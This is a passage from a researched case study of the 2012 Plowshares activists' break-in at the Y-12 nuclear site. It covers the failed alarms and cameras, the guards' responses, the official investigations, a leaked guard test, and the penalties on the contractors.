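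The three called themselves Transform Now Plowshares. According to Truthdig, the Plowshares movement began in 1980, when a group of radical pacifists, including the Catholic priests Daniel and Philip Berrigan, secretly entered a nuclear missile plant in Pennsylvania and used hammers on what they found there. The name refers to the prophet Isaiah's vision of people beating swords into plowshares. The Nation counts nearly 100 similar acts of "symbolic disarmament" since then, in the United States, Europe, Australia and New Zealand.

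Y-12 had also seen protests before. In September 2010 about 200 activists gathered there to mark the movement's 30th anniversary, and police arrested 14 who walked onto the plant's land and prayed. The 2012 group came secretly at night and headed for the most heavily protected part of the site.

The activists carried copies of a letter saying they had come to "invite transformation, undo the past and present work of Y-12" and to stop any expansion of the plant, where the government was planning a new $6.5 billion uranium facility. Huotari (2012), in *Special agent says Y-12 intruders entered from north, cut fences, activated alarms*, quotes the letter from a federal agent's affidavit. The activists had studied the site on Google Earth, intended to be arrested, and accepted that guards might kill them.

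"We never expected to get that far," Rice said of reaching the building, in an interview for the Center for Public Integrity's *How an 82-year-old exposed security lapses at nuclear facilities*. She said they would have been happy to leave some banners at the first fence.

### From the ridge to the fences

The uranium storage building is a white, windowless block longer than a football field, with a guard tower at each corner. Its designers first planned to bury it under an earth mound. According to the Center for Public Integrity, NNSA switched to an exposed building after the operating contractor advised that it would be quicker and cheaper to build and easier to defend. DOE's inspector general disagreed at the time, calculating that the exposed version would cost $25 million more to build and would need a guard force four times larger, adding $177 million over the building's life. NNSA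 kept the exposed design, which relied heavily on the surrounding fences and guards.

The activists approached from the north. According to the affidavit, they crossed a boundary fence with "No Trespassing" signs, climbed a partly wooded hill and crossed another boundary fence on the ridge. They then walked about 600 metres, across a road that employees often used, to the first of three eight-foot fences around the protected area. Rice recalled that the approach took a few hours and that they ducked whenever a guard vehicle drove by.

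Accounts differ on how many fences they cut or crossed. The affidavit describes five, the appeal court four and the inspector general three. The totals probably include different fences, since only the inner three had sensors. Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman explained the layout under oath at a hearing on September 12, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013). Joe Barton, a Republican congressman, thought it lax that anyone with wire cutters could walk up to a sensored fence before an alarm sounded. Poneman replied that the first sensor had to go somewhere, and that protecting the ridge would mean securing acres and acres of land.

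Poneman's point was reasonable, because the inner fences should have given the guards enough time. Sensors were supposed to go off when intruders got through the first inner fence, and several alarms at once were supposed to bring guards within one or two minutes. Nothing had yet gone wrong with the alarm system when the activists reached that fence, although the roving patrols that the guard company had cut might have met them earlier.

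### Alarms without an assessment

The activists cut the first sensored fence with bolt cutters, crawled through and hung a banner on the back of it. They reached the second fence at about 4:15 a.m., according to Literary Hub. Boertje-Obed thought this fence might be electrified and tried to cut around the sensor wires he could see, but the group still severed alarm wires, according to the affidavit. They heard no sirens and saw no guards, and Boertje-Obed took the silence as a sign that God was with them.

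The alarms were reaching the guard force, although in the first days the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Unprecedented security breach at the key U.S. HEU storage facility* (2012) noted conflicting accounts of whether the system had detected the intrusion properly. The DOE Office of Inspector General then found that the guard force knew immediately that several alarms had gone off. Schneider's *At Oak Ridge* (2014) reports that an NNSA spokesman confirmed the monitoring system had received all of them. The independent assessment in May had been right about the alarm equipment.

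The guards then had to find out what had caused the alarms. A fixed camera should have shown them that stretch of fence, but it had been out of service for about six months. Glenn Podonsky, whose office was then inspecting the site, told the September 12 hearing that two cameras had been out. One had an internal fault that took 24 hours to fix, and his inspectors told him that the other only needed someone to flip a circuit breaker.

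Another piece of equipment had a detection feature that was not working, and nobody knew how long it had been broken. Technicians had tested only whether the device was sending a "feed", not whether all its features worked. In the terms of DOE's 1995 order, they had tested its operability but not its effectiveness. The inspector general thought a working feature would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. At least one security officer said it would have revealed them before they cut the innermost fence.

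An officer at a post inside the building, beside where the activists came in, checked the area with a pan-tilt-zoom camera, which an operator can turn and zoom remotely. NNSA's procedures allowed this kind of camera for assessing alarms only if it was locked in position, partly because an intruder could watch where it was pointing and stay out of view. Guard force officials believed that using it unlocked was acceptable. The camera did show the intruders breaching the barriers, but the officer missed them. Two had already come through the outermost of the three fences and were cutting the next.

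At the same time, another officer silenced a local alarm without looking through a gun port or the viewing glass. This would have been the easiest of the night's failures to avoid, because looking outside required no camera, repair or extra money.

The operator in the central alarm station may have had a harder job than usual. Y-12 had finished switching to a new alarm-monitoring system, Argus, in May. The operating contractor later told NNSA that the display was text-based and could become "somewhat busy", and that the operator on duty was still adjusting to it. The site had also not updated its instructions for responding to alarms. The contractor was defending its contract when it wrote this, so it had reason to blame something other than poor management. Its account still seems plausible, and it would make the contractor responsible for the outdated instructions.

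According to the Chattanooga Times Free Press, the same reply included an admission that the multiple alarms "suggested a pathway was being followed" and that protocol required sending a patrol team to the point of the break-in, but nobody sent an officer promptly.

The activists got through the last fence at 4:29, according to the times in the excerpt. On Poneman's figures, an alarm at 4:15 should have brought guards by about 4:17, some 12 minutes earlier. The fences therefore delayed the group long enough for guards to have arrived. NNSA had dropped plans for another barrier around the building before finishing construction in 2008. One official told the inspector general that the building's own security features made the barrier unnecessary, while others blamed the budget. The inspector general thought it would have complicated, delayed or perhaps prevented the intrusion. That is fair,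 but a few more minutes of delay help only if guards are responding.

### At the wall

Once through the fences, the three crossed open, floodlit asphalt. Boertje-Obed painted "Woe to an empire of blood" in red letters two feet high. Walli painted "The fruit of justice is peace" on the base of a guard tower, and Rice strung red tape marked "Danger: Nuclear Crime Zone" between posts. They poured human blood from six baby bottles down the walls. Fellow activists had donated the blood, including a man who had died in 2008 and whose donation the group had kept frozen. Then they took turns hitting the base of the tower with hammers.

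The activists thought they heard people talking in the tower above them. The guards had heard the hammering but assumed it was maintenance workers. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the guards ignored the noise, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote that guards responded to it at around 4:30. If the Bulletin is right, the hammering may have brought the first officer sooner than the alarms did.

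The officers explained their mistake by saying that workers often turned up outside the building at night without warning. NNSA questioned this. The plant's shift superintendents confirmed to the inspector general that roofers, utility crews and fire staff worked there early in the morning, but said that the guard company took part in approving such work. He could not reconcile the two accounts. Both could be true if the approvals reached the guard company's office but not the officers on duty, though no public evidence establishes this.

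Even if crews did arrive unannounced, hammering just after several fence alarms should have made the officers suspicious. The officers had probably explained away each sign separately.

Nobody got into the building, and the public evidence does not show that these three, or a better-equipped group, could have stolen uranium. Poneman told Congress that many more layers of defence separated the outer security fence from the sensitive material. But the activists reached the wall before anyone challenged them, and attackers with explosives would have had the same amount of time to use them.

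### The first officer

According to Literary Hub, Kirk Garland arrived in a patrol vehicle at 4:35. He was 52 and had guarded DOE sites for 30 years, most of them at the Rocky Flats plant near Denver. The group offered him bread and read a message aloud, according to Justia's summary of the court record in *United States v. Walli* (2015).

A colleague had dispatched Garland by cell phone, and the second officer to respond also got the call that way. Site security plans generally prohibited this. Guards were supposed to use an encrypted radio system, which recorded transmissions and let everyone on the channel hear them. NNSA policy did not make clear that radio took priority, which may have confused people. Because the guards used cell phones, investigators had no complete record of what they said to each other that night.

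The inspector general harshly criticized Garland's conduct, reporting that he stayed in his vehicle for a short time answering a supervisor's call and did not notice the three activists until they walked up and "surrendered". He did not draw his weapon or protect it from being grabbed, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks.

Garland disputed much of this. He told Oak Ridge Today that he had spent three to five minutes alone with the activists, that they followed his spoken orders and that he called for backup. "They posed no threat," he said. The trial evidence partly supports his account. AlterNet (2013) reported that he saw three people walking towards him, noticed the painted walls, concluded from his years at Rocky Flats that they were anti-nuclear protesters and told the operations centre.

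Accounts also differ on whether Garland kept watching the activists. The inspector general found that after the supervisor arrived and told Garland to provide cover, Garland repeatedly looked away at other parts of the site. Rice said that he never took his eyes off them, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*. She may have sympathised with Garland, who had treated her gently and lost his job, but she was also one of the few witnesses.

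Garland was right about who the intruders were, and his restraint may have prevented a death. But he could not have known what was in their backpacks, or whether this harmless-looking group was a diversion for other people cutting through the fence behind them. His training may partly explain his response. He said that Y-12 had never taught him how to handle demonstrators, although other sites had.

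### The supervisor and the lockdown

According to Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 protester case expected to go to jury this afternoon* (2013), the second officer to arrive was Sergeant Chad Riggs, who later testified at the trial. He was presumably the supervisor who, in the inspector general's account, secured the scene. Rice remembered that the second guard came several minutes after the first and was the first to draw a gun. Eight more guard vehicles soon lined up behind.

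A lieutenant then ordered a lockdown of the entire protected area. The guards activated vehicle barriers, sent out tactical teams and armoured vehicles, and searched for other intruders. Rice recalled that when the security chief arrived, he first asked whether anyone else was with them. By then, any other intruders would have had a long head start. Guards handcuffed the three activists and kept them sitting on the ground for hours, until agents from the inspector general's office arrived to arrest them. Their prosecution lasted until 2015.

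The slow response may have saved the activists' lives. According to FindLaw's text of the appeal opinion, they had crossed several zones where guards could use lethal force. Inspector General Gregory Friedman told Congress that marksmen in the guard force said they might have shot the trespassers if they had seen them clearly. Better assessment of the intrusion would have protected the uranium sooner, but it would also have put armed guards in front of three unidentified people in the dark.

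### How long it took

DOE classified its timeline of the intrusion, so public estimates of how long it took come from the activists and journalists. They range from 20 minutes to more than two hours.

The excerpt from Zak's book, which gives the most precise times, puts 20 minutes between the second fence and Garland's arrival, including six at the building. Six minutes seems short for the painting, pouring and hammering. Rice estimated that cutting the fences and waiting at the building took about 15 minutes each. The Project On Government Oversight's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* puts the wait at 20 minutes, and the anthropologist Gusterson (2015) puts it at half an hour.

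The Arms Control Association's *Security Breached at HEU Facility* reports that guards caught the group after more than two hours. That figure probably includes the walk over the ridge, not just the time guards spent ignoring alarms, since Walli said the group had been at the plant for at least two hours. Most of the evidence is consistent with the first guard arriving about 20 to 30 minutes after the first alarm. Even 20 minutes is ten times the two-minute standard Poneman gave.

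### Why the cameras stayed broken

The two cameras were out for six months mainly because Y-12 gave their repair low priority, since the faults were easy to fix. Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant", which allowed repairs to wait, while Pantex classed its cameras as "critical". DOE required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours. NNSA officials told the inspector general that similar sites met this target, but he did not verify it. A senior contractor official at Y-12 said that critical items there were due for repair within five to ten days, then acknowledged that this was a goal, not a requirement.

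The repair backlog also grew because of the site's security upgrade, on which Y-12 was spending tens of millions of dollars. The same maintenance workers had to look after the old equipment and install the new, with no extra staff.

It is unclear what share of the cameras were not working that night. The historian Wellerstein (2016) put it at 10 percent. Gusterson, citing the reporter Frank Munger, put it at 20 percent. Schneier (2015) reproduced Gusterson's passage in *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities*. The share probably matters less than the fact that one of the broken cameras covered the place where the activists came in.

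Podonsky told Congress that his office had already found serious weaknesses at Y-12 during a full inspection in 2008. The site made corrections in 2009, but he believed they had deteriorated over the next two years. He thought the intrusion might not have happened if the site had completely fixed the problems and kept them fixed.

After the intrusion, Y-12 took less than 24 hours to reclassify the cameras as critical. One of the repaired cameras broke again within days.

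### What false alarms do to guards

The guards who missed the activists were used to false alarms. Friedman blamed the alarms on "critters and squirrels and other things" and thought the guards had become somewhat numb to them. Loretta Sanchez, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee responsible for the weapons programme, said there were "hundreds of false alarms a day" in a statement printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). Wellerstein wrote of thousands a day. Neither gave a source, but Sanchez's figure is probably safer to use because she had access to official briefings.

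The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) found that Y-12 had connected its new monitoring system to old sensors and wiring cabinets, which significantly increased the number of false or nuisance alarms. The upgrade continued until 2014, so it is unclear how much of the increase had happened by July 2012.

The table illustrates the effect of so many false alarms, using invented figures of one real intrusion every ten years and ten alarms per intrusion. The rate of 300 false alarms a day represents Sanchez's "hundreds", and 3,000 represents Wellerstein's "thousands". The first row is for an invented, much quieter site.

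| False alarms a day | False alarms in ten years | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,950 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 300 | 1,095,000 | about 1 in 110,000 |
| 3,000 | 10,950,000 | about 1 in 1.1 million |

A guard at the site with 300 false alarms a day who assumed that every alarm was false would be right about 109,999 times out of 110,000. He may be trained to treat each alarm as real, but he learns on the job to expect a false one. Nearly every alarm would be false even at the quiet site, so guards there would still need to check each one, but having fewer false alarms makes that practical.

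When a camera is out, a guard has to check the alarm in person. If each trip took ten minutes (another invented number), checking all 300 alarms would take 50 hours of guard time a day, or about six guards working eight-hour shifts. If only a tenth of the cameras were out and alarms were spread evenly, guards would still have to make 30 trips a day and would almost never find an intruder.

Such trips were the usual compensatory measure for a broken camera and can work well for a day or two, but at Y-12 they went on for months. Friedman told Congress that the measures had been in place so long they "lost their character as a short-term measure". A senior NNSA security official thought that overusing them, combined with the false alarms, might have made the guards complacent.

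On paper, a guard was covering for each broken camera, but that guard might not have known the camera was broken. Nobody told the guards at the start of a shift which equipment was out, so they often found out only when they tried to use it to check an alarm. The guards and the cameras belonged to two different contractors, which probably contributed to the problem.

Steven Erhart, the federal manager responsible for Y-12, was asked at the trial whether the site had a culture of complacency. He preferred the phrase "a normalization of the deviation from the optimum", according to The Nuclear Resister's *Jury finds Transform Now Plowshares guilty*, a report by supporters of the activists. His description was fairly accurate, as people at the site had got used to working with broken equipment.

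The low odds that any single alarm was real are not a full excuse for the response, because the activists set off several in a line. If 300 false alarms a day were spread evenly and at random over 30 stretches of fence, each with an outer, a middle and an inner sensor, any one sensor would have about a 3.4 percent chance of going off in a given quarter-hour. The chance of all three sensors on one stretch going off in the same quarter-hour would be 0.034 × 0.034 × 0.034, or about 1 in 25,000. With 30 stretches and 96 quarter-hours in a day, that would happen by accident about once every nine days, or roughly 400 times in ten years.

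If one real intrusion also produced that pattern in those ten years, the chance that a given set of three alarms was real would be about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 110,000 for a single alarm. The layout is invented, and the true chance would be lower than 1 in 400 because a storm or a deer can set off several sensors at once. Even so, sending a patrol every time three linked alarms went off would have meant perhaps a few wasted trips a week.

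## August 2012 to 2013: what the investigations blamed

By the end of 2012, six groups had examined the intrusion or the way DOE managed its security.

| Investigator | When | What it examined |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's inspector general | Report of August 29, 2012 | The night itself, through interviews with officials, guards and alarm operators |
| B&W Y-12, the operating contractor | August 2012 | Its own performance and assurance system |
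| A team led by NNSA's security office | Soon after the intrusion | The factors that allowed it |
| Office of Health, Safety and Security | Report of September 28, 2012 | The whole site's security, including force-on-force and no-notice tests |
| NNSA task force under Brigadier General Sandra Finan of the Air Force | 90 days, ending in November 2012 | NNSA's security organisation and oversight |
| Three outside experts chosen by the Energy Secretary | Letters of December 6, 2012 | How DOE managed security at its sites |

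The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, which was independent of both NNSA and the contractors, published its *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) a month after the intrusion. Its staff did not have time to verify some of what NNSA told them, and they left some details out of the public version for security reasons.

The Office of Health, Safety and Security had more time and could test the guards as well as interview them, but much less of its work is public. ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014) describes a heavily redacted 110-page copy of the office's report, which the trade publication obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The office was also partly judging itself, because in January 2009 it had reported some of the weaknesses that later helped the activists. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management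 and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013) records Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman telling a March 2013 hearing that the office acknowledged it should have followed up harder.

The investigators largely agreed that the problems were broken equipment, too many false alarms, a poor response by the guards and weak federal oversight. According to GAO, even the team led by NNSA's security office listed ineffective federal oversight among the causes. NNSA had no obvious reason to blame itself unfairly, so this finding deserves some weight.

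House subcommittees held hearings on the Y-12 breach on September 12 and 13, 2012. Oak Ridge Today's *Second House panel questions federal officials on Y-12 security breach* (2012) reports that members at the first hearing called the breach "appalling" and that one questioned whether private contractors should protect nuclear facilities at all.

The inspector general listed causes without ranking them. When the chairman of the first hearing pressed him on who was to blame, he gave the contractors "a major share of responsibility" and called the federal officials' reaction to the broken cameras "much too passive, much too lethargic", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

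### Separate contracts for guards and equipment

NNSA had put B&W Y-12 in charge of the alarms and cameras, including testing them, but had hired the guards directly from another company, WSI Oak Ridge, so neither company worked for the other. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and one of the three outside experts, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the companies were not communicating well and that each could blame the other.

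The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General had found a similar problem at Y-12 before. In 2006 it reported that 90 new concrete barriers there had gun ports too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard company could have corrected the measurements before construction but had not passed them on.

Something similar happened during the $85 million security upgrade under way in 2012. WSI raised many concerns and recommended delaying parts of the work. A joint working group identified several issues it considered significant for security. B&W's project manager decided that many of them did not affect the protection of the site's materials and postponed them. He could not tell the inspector general how many had been dealt with by the time of the intrusion.

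The split probably also weakened the incentive to repair cameras. While a camera stayed broken, B&W saved a technician's time, but WSI's guards had to walk to the fence. A single company would have employed both the technician and the guards.

But separate contracts cannot be the whole explanation. NNSA also hired the guards at its Nevada site directly, and reviewers did not find Y-12's problems widespread at other sites with Category I material. Separate contracts also do not explain why an officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, because that failure occurred within one company.

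### The barrier NNSA left out

Other parts of Y-12's protected area had the kind of delay barrier that NNSA dropped from the uranium storage building, and officials told the inspector general that other sites did too. After the intrusion, Y-12 began adding fortifications around the building. This makes it harder to argue that the barrier had been unnecessary, although a site under that much criticism might have added fortifications even if they were unnecessary.

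Whether the barrier would have kept the activists off the wall depends on why the first guard came. According to the most precise public timeline, he arrived six minutes after they got through the last fence. If he was responding to the fence alarms, any barrier that took more than six minutes to cross would have been enough. But one account suggests he came because somebody reported hammering, in which case the barrier would mostly have delayed both the hammering and his arrival.

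### Patrols, guard cuts and technicians

Budget pressure had already reduced patrols before the intrusion. This gave guards fewer chances of meeting the three activists during the hours they spent walking in, though the activists did hide from passing vehicles. Larger staff cuts were planned but had not yet happened. WSI planned to cut 70 jobs, and the Office of Health, Safety and Security reported that B&W planned to cut 55 guards. These may be different versions of the same plan. NNSA cancelled the cuts after the intrusion, so they could have affected that night only through morale.

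The shortage of technicians mattered more. According to ExchangeMonitor, Y-12 had asked for more people to maintain its alarms, but NNSA headquarters recommended fewer, even though the maintenance programme was already inadequate. Managers then moved maintenance workers onto the new Argus alarm system to finish installing it by the end of fiscal 2012. The Office of Health, Safety and Security also criticised contractors' performance incentives, some of which emphasised finishing projects early and under budget. A contractor could therefore do well under its contract by installing new equipment on time while the old equipment stayed broken.

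C. Donald Alston, a retired Air Force major general and another of the outside experts, put more blame on how the site introduced the new system. Y-12 had chosen an upgrade that he remembered costing $60 million to $70 million over an option costing more than $100 million. The site started using it even though its flaws were widely known. He thought headquarters should have required a proper operational test first.

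Alston also told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the system produced hundreds of false or nuisance alarms a month, far fewer than the "hundreds of false alarms a day" that Loretta Sanchez had described. At 300 a month, and still assuming one real intrusion every ten years that sets off ten alarms, the chance that a given alarm was real would be about 1 in 3,650 instead of 1 in 110,000. Guards would still have learned to expect false alarms. But checking ten a day in person, at ten minutes each, would have taken less than two hours, so if Alston was right, the workload was a poor excuse for not checking them.

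Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012, so it was not short of money overall, and the camera faults were easy to fix. Budget pressure made the repair backlog worse, but someone still chose which repairs to delay. Finan thought fixing NNSA's security organisation would take a small number of extra staff and no massive increase in funding.

### Federal oversight

According to GAO, the Office of Health, Safety and Security found that the contractors' authority to make security decisions appeared to be "unconstrained" and cited NNSA's policies as a contributing factor. It also concluded that weak oversight and assurance systems had "essentially blinded" NNSA's senior managers to the state of security at Y-12.

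Finan's task force found that lower-level NNSA staff understood the problems and tried to report them, but middle managers suppressed the reports, which was another reason senior managers did not know. Finan also thought the federal officials at each site were a poor source of criticism because they had spent their careers there and identified with its work. Better data from the contractors would not have solved either problem.

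NNSA disputed part of this. In February 2013 one of its senior officials said that "eyes on, hands off" oversight had never applied to security and that some federal employees had misunderstood. Poneman compared the misunderstanding to a children's game of telephone. This defence is correct about the written policy, but about a week before the intrusion Don Cook, who ran NNSA's weapons programmes, had said publicly that eyes-on, hands-off oversight of the laboratories and plants "has been my aspiration for several years". The sites had reported to Cook's part of NNSA for years, and the agency had announced a change only that month, so an official at Y-12 could reasonably have taken him at his word.

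Finan also criticised how NNSA traded off cost against protection. The same people set the security requirements and managed the budget, so they lost sight of what the sites needed. Senior leaders never got to choose between paying for a requirement and accepting the risk, because people further down had already accepted the risk by default. James Noel of GAO had given a similar warning in 2004 against mixing the threat with the budget.

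Federal oversight is probably the most important of these causes. NNSA had signed both contracts, dropped the barrier and pressed for the savings. Although its officials at Y-12 did not silence the alarm or misread the camera, they received the daily list of broken equipment and were the only people in a position to make both companies fix it.

### Would a tougher threat standard have helped?

The inspector general's public report does not identify the threat standard as a cause. GAO came closer to blaming it when it criticised the December 2011 memorandum directing Y-12 to stop working towards full compliance with the 2008 policy.

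A tougher adversary baseline would mainly have required Y-12 to defeat more attackers, or better-armed ones. That would have improved the guards' odds of winning a fight (neutralization), but on July 28 the guards did not get there in time (interruption). The table compares the two remedies using invented numbers. It counts only the fence alarms because the activists were trying to reach the wall.

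| Invented example | Interruption | Neutralization | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken camera, existing guards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Broken camera, unbeatable guards | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Working camera, existing guards | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Repairing the camera multiplies effectiveness by eight here, while making the guards unbeatable adds almost nothing. The repair would still improve effectiveness far more even if the invented numbers were badly off.

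A tougher standard might still have helped indirectly. It could have made patrol cuts harder to justify, and planners might have restored the missing barrier to gain time against a stronger group of attackers. But both effects depended on the site complying, and Y-12 had not fully met even the existing standard.

Finan had a different complaint about the standard. She told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that planners had assumed a site able to fight terrorists could also handle all the "lesser includeds", smaller threats such as protesters, and so had never looked at those separately. Her argument fits what happened after the first guard arrived, since Kirk Garland said that Y-12 had never taught him how to deal with demonstrators. It fits the missed alarms less well, because terrorists would also have had to cross the fences, and a broken camera would have hidden them too. If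 the baseline needed changing, the evidence supports testing the site against a wider range of intruders more than it supports assuming a larger number.

### Was the uranium ever in danger?

Members of both parties thought the country had been lucky. At the September 12 hearing, Joe Barton said of Megan Rice, "If she had been a terrorist, the Lord only knows what could have happened." Michael Burgess, another Texas Republican, said at the March hearing that a break-in by people with more sinister motives could have had "catastrophic results" for the region and the nation.

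DOE answered that the fences were only the outermost of many layers of defence, including the building itself. The three activists had only hand tools and did not want to enter the building, so there is no serious case that they themselves endangered the uranium.

The activists took about 14 minutes to get from the second fence through the last one, partly because they were avoiding wires. If a trained team had done it in four minutes and the guards had responded just as slowly, the team would have had about 16 minutes at the wall before the first guard arrived, and that guard would have been alone. The outside experts had also considered deception. The chairman of the March hearing noted that Meserve's letter said terrorists may train to look unthreatening.

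However, this calculation probably exaggerates what attackers would have gained. The guards could mistake hammering for maintenance, but blowing a hole in the wall would have ended that confusion at once, and armed guards were posted in the building. The attackers would still have had surprise and the time to put people and explosives where they wanted them.

That could still be a serious loss wherever the guards had to deny attackers access to the material. Whether the inner layers would have stopped a well-equipped team depends on how long the walls and vaults would have delayed it and how quickly the guards inside could have reacted. DOE keeps both secret. The uranium may have been safe, but outsiders have only DOE's word for it, and DOE had also believed that Y-12, which Inspector General Gregory Friedman called "the Fort Knox of the Department," was one of its best-protected sites.

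### The leaked test

The Office of Health, Safety and Security began inspecting Y-12 on August 27, a month after the intrusion. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, one of its inspectors found a written test in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. The answers were already circulating, and a sample of guards was due to take the test the next day.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how the test spread:

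1. The inspectors sent it by encrypted email to B&W and to NNSA's local office, asking them to check it for accuracy. They had designated the recipients "trusted agents", people allowed to see test material in advance.
2. B&W forwarded it to a manager at WSI who was not a trusted agent. He sent it to two officers, who were not trusted agents either.
3. One of those officers returned comments. He then told a daily meeting of supervisors about revised "job knowledge questions" and emailed them to the shift captains, to help them prepare guards for the inspection.
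4. At least two captains passed the test on, and a lieutenant made copies for ordinary guards.

The inspector general established that the test and its answers had leaked to the people it was meant to test, but not that anyone intended to cheat. Everyone at WSI denied it, and he had no direct evidence against them, though he found their testimony doubtful. According to Oak Ridge Today, the document was labeled "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key", and he did not believe the supervisors when they said they had not noticed the label.

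An altered email made the denials harder to believe. In the original, the officer who sent the questions to the captains warned that it would not be a good idea for a guard to have them in hand "during an audit". WSI's written response to B&W about the leak included a second version without those words. The officer said he had started to edit the message because he feared people would misread it, then changed his mind but printed the wrong version by accident. The inspector general could not determine whether this was an honest mistake or a cover-up. WSI concluded that the officer had been less than truthful and dismissed him.

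The sender warned against being caught with the questions during an audit, which is hard to explain if he thought they were ordinary study material. The innocent explanation does have some support. The supervisors said that the questions resembled the ones they already used for practice, the inspectors' email contained no instructions about protecting them, and DOE's order on trusted agents did not mention written knowledge tests.

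The inspector general had already reported in January 2004 that two guards were improperly allowed to see computer simulations of four scenarios before a performance test at Y-12. He had also received information about improper conduct in tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

NNSA blamed the 2012 leak on an official at the contractor B&W who had abused the trusted agent system, and denied that its own approach to oversight had contributed. The inspector general thought the problem began earlier, when inspectors had to ask the contractor to review a test of contractor performance. The federal security official at Y-12 who received the test said that commenting on it was not his role. The inspectors explained that federal officials at many sites did not know enough about guard operations to review such tests. The inspector general had the better argument, because although the B&W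 official misused his position, he would not have had the test to forward if a federal official had been able to review it.

The same B&W official said that he had handled inspection material similarly at another high-security site. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General later clarified, at B&W's request, that he had described sharing tests with guard managers for validation, and that readers should not conclude that he routinely gave the tests to the guards. Even if so, earlier tests elsewhere may have leaked without anyone noticing.

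### Was Y-12 an exception?

The Energy Secretary had ordered a quick review of every DOE site with Category I material to see whether the same problems existed elsewhere. The Office of Health, Safety and Security led it and released the results in June 2013. According to GAO, the reviewers found that the risks behind the intrusion were concentrated at Y-12. They judged the other sites adequately protected against a terrorist attack, and thought NNSA's other sites would probably have stopped an intrusion like the one in July.

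Finan had described Y-12 as part of a pattern of poor security management across NNSA. The two findings are compatible, because Finan studied the federal organisation while the review assessed protection at the sites. All NNSA sites had been through the same reforms under the same headquarters, but some had resisted the changes or kept up their own inspections. Pantex, for example, had stricter practices than Y-12 on repairs and compensatory measures. Weak oversight from headquarters seems to have made a failure possible at any site, while local decisions determined where it happened.

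The office that gave the reassurance about the other sites had suspended its full inspections of NNSA sites for about two years. DOE seems to have recognised that a quick review was not enough. It also ordered full inspections of all the Category I sites, including force-on-force tests and some exercises with little or no notice.

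## 2012 to 2015: consequences for contractors, officials, guards and activists

The first penalties came on August 10, 2012, thirteen days after the intrusion, when NNSA threatened to end B&W Y-12's contract to run the site. The same day, the plant manager retired, and WSI Oak Ridge dismissed Kirk Garland, the officer who had reached the activists first.

### The end of WSI's contract

NNSA made its threat in a "show cause" letter, which gives a contractor a set time to explain why the government should not terminate its contract. Jill Albaugh, the NNSA contracting officer, gave B&W 30 days. According to Oak Ridge Today, she wrote of "an inappropriate Y-12 cultural mindset" and tentatively blamed both B&W and WSI. Oak Ridge Today's *B&W Y-12 says it has made compelling case to keep contract* (2012) reports that B&W replied on September 10 but declined to publish its answer, citing security.

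NNSA transferred WSI's contract to B&W and dropped a plan for a single guard contract covering Y-12 and Pantex, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Security Breach Sparks Shift on Y-12 Pantex Mgmt., Security Contracts*. The Project On Government Oversight called it "almost laughable" that WSI would now report to B&W instead of the government. The timing was awkward because B&W took charge of the guards while it was still explaining why its own cameras had not worked. But the transfer put guards and equipment under one contractor, ending a split that investigators had criticised.

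On August 31, two days after an inspector found the leaked test, WSI received its own warning that its contract might be terminated. On September 28 NNSA recommended ending the contract, and B&W announced that evening that it would do so. *B&W Y-12 will terminate WSI Oak Ridge security contract* (Huotari, 2012) reports that WSI had guarded Y-12 for about a dozen years.

B&W offered all of WSI's active guards and other union staff jobs at their existing pay and benefits, and considered supervisors and support staff separately, according to ExchangeMonitor's *After Firing WSI, B&W Y-12 to Begin Absorbing Pro Force Work Today*. The termination therefore removed WSI and perhaps some of its managers, but left most of the guard force in place. NNSA had little choice, because new guards would have needed security clearances before they could start.

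Albaugh wrote on the same day that B&W had not resolved NNSA's concerns either, and reminded the company that past performance would count in future competitions. NNSA still recommended extending B&W's contract, which was due to expire two days later. B&W could absorb a guard force within weeks, but nobody was ready to take over a uranium plant that quickly, and NNSA was already choosing the next operator.

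### What B&W lost in fees

Under its contract, the government reimbursed B&W's costs and paid it a fee, which was the company's profit. B&W earned $35.9 million of a possible $60.9 million in fees in fiscal 2012. NNSA attributed $12.2 million of the shortfall to the intrusion, according to *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* (Huotari, 2013). B&W lost its entire security-related fee, and NNSA deducted another $10 million for overall management.

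If those two deductions make up the whole $12.2 million, the security-related fee was about $2.2 million, less than 4 percent of the total available. A manager deciding in the spring of 2012 whether to send a technician to fix a broken camera could see that this amount depended on meeting the contract's security goals, but the $10 million deduction was much harder to predict.

B&W lost about as much for other reasons. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report for Babcock and Wilcox Y-12 Technical Services, LLC* describes a serious failure in the design of the planned uranium processing facility. The design was supposedly more than 75 percent complete when the team concluded the equipment would not fit in the building. The mistake added an estimated $539 million and 13 months to the project, and NNSA refused to pay the fees tied to the design milestones.

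NNSA was also more lenient about the intrusion than it could have been. Its evaluators wrote that the intrusion alone would have cost B&W its whole fee for operations, but they gave B&W credit for replacing sensors, speeding up repairs and reorganising security in the last two months of the fiscal year. They rated its operations "satisfactory" overall, though they rated both security management and physical security "unsatisfactory".

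Paying for quick repairs is sensible, because a contractor that has already lost its whole fee has no financial reason to hurry. But it also let B&W recover some of its fee by fixing problems it should have fixed before the intrusion embarrassed it publicly.

| Amount for comparison | Total | $12.2 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
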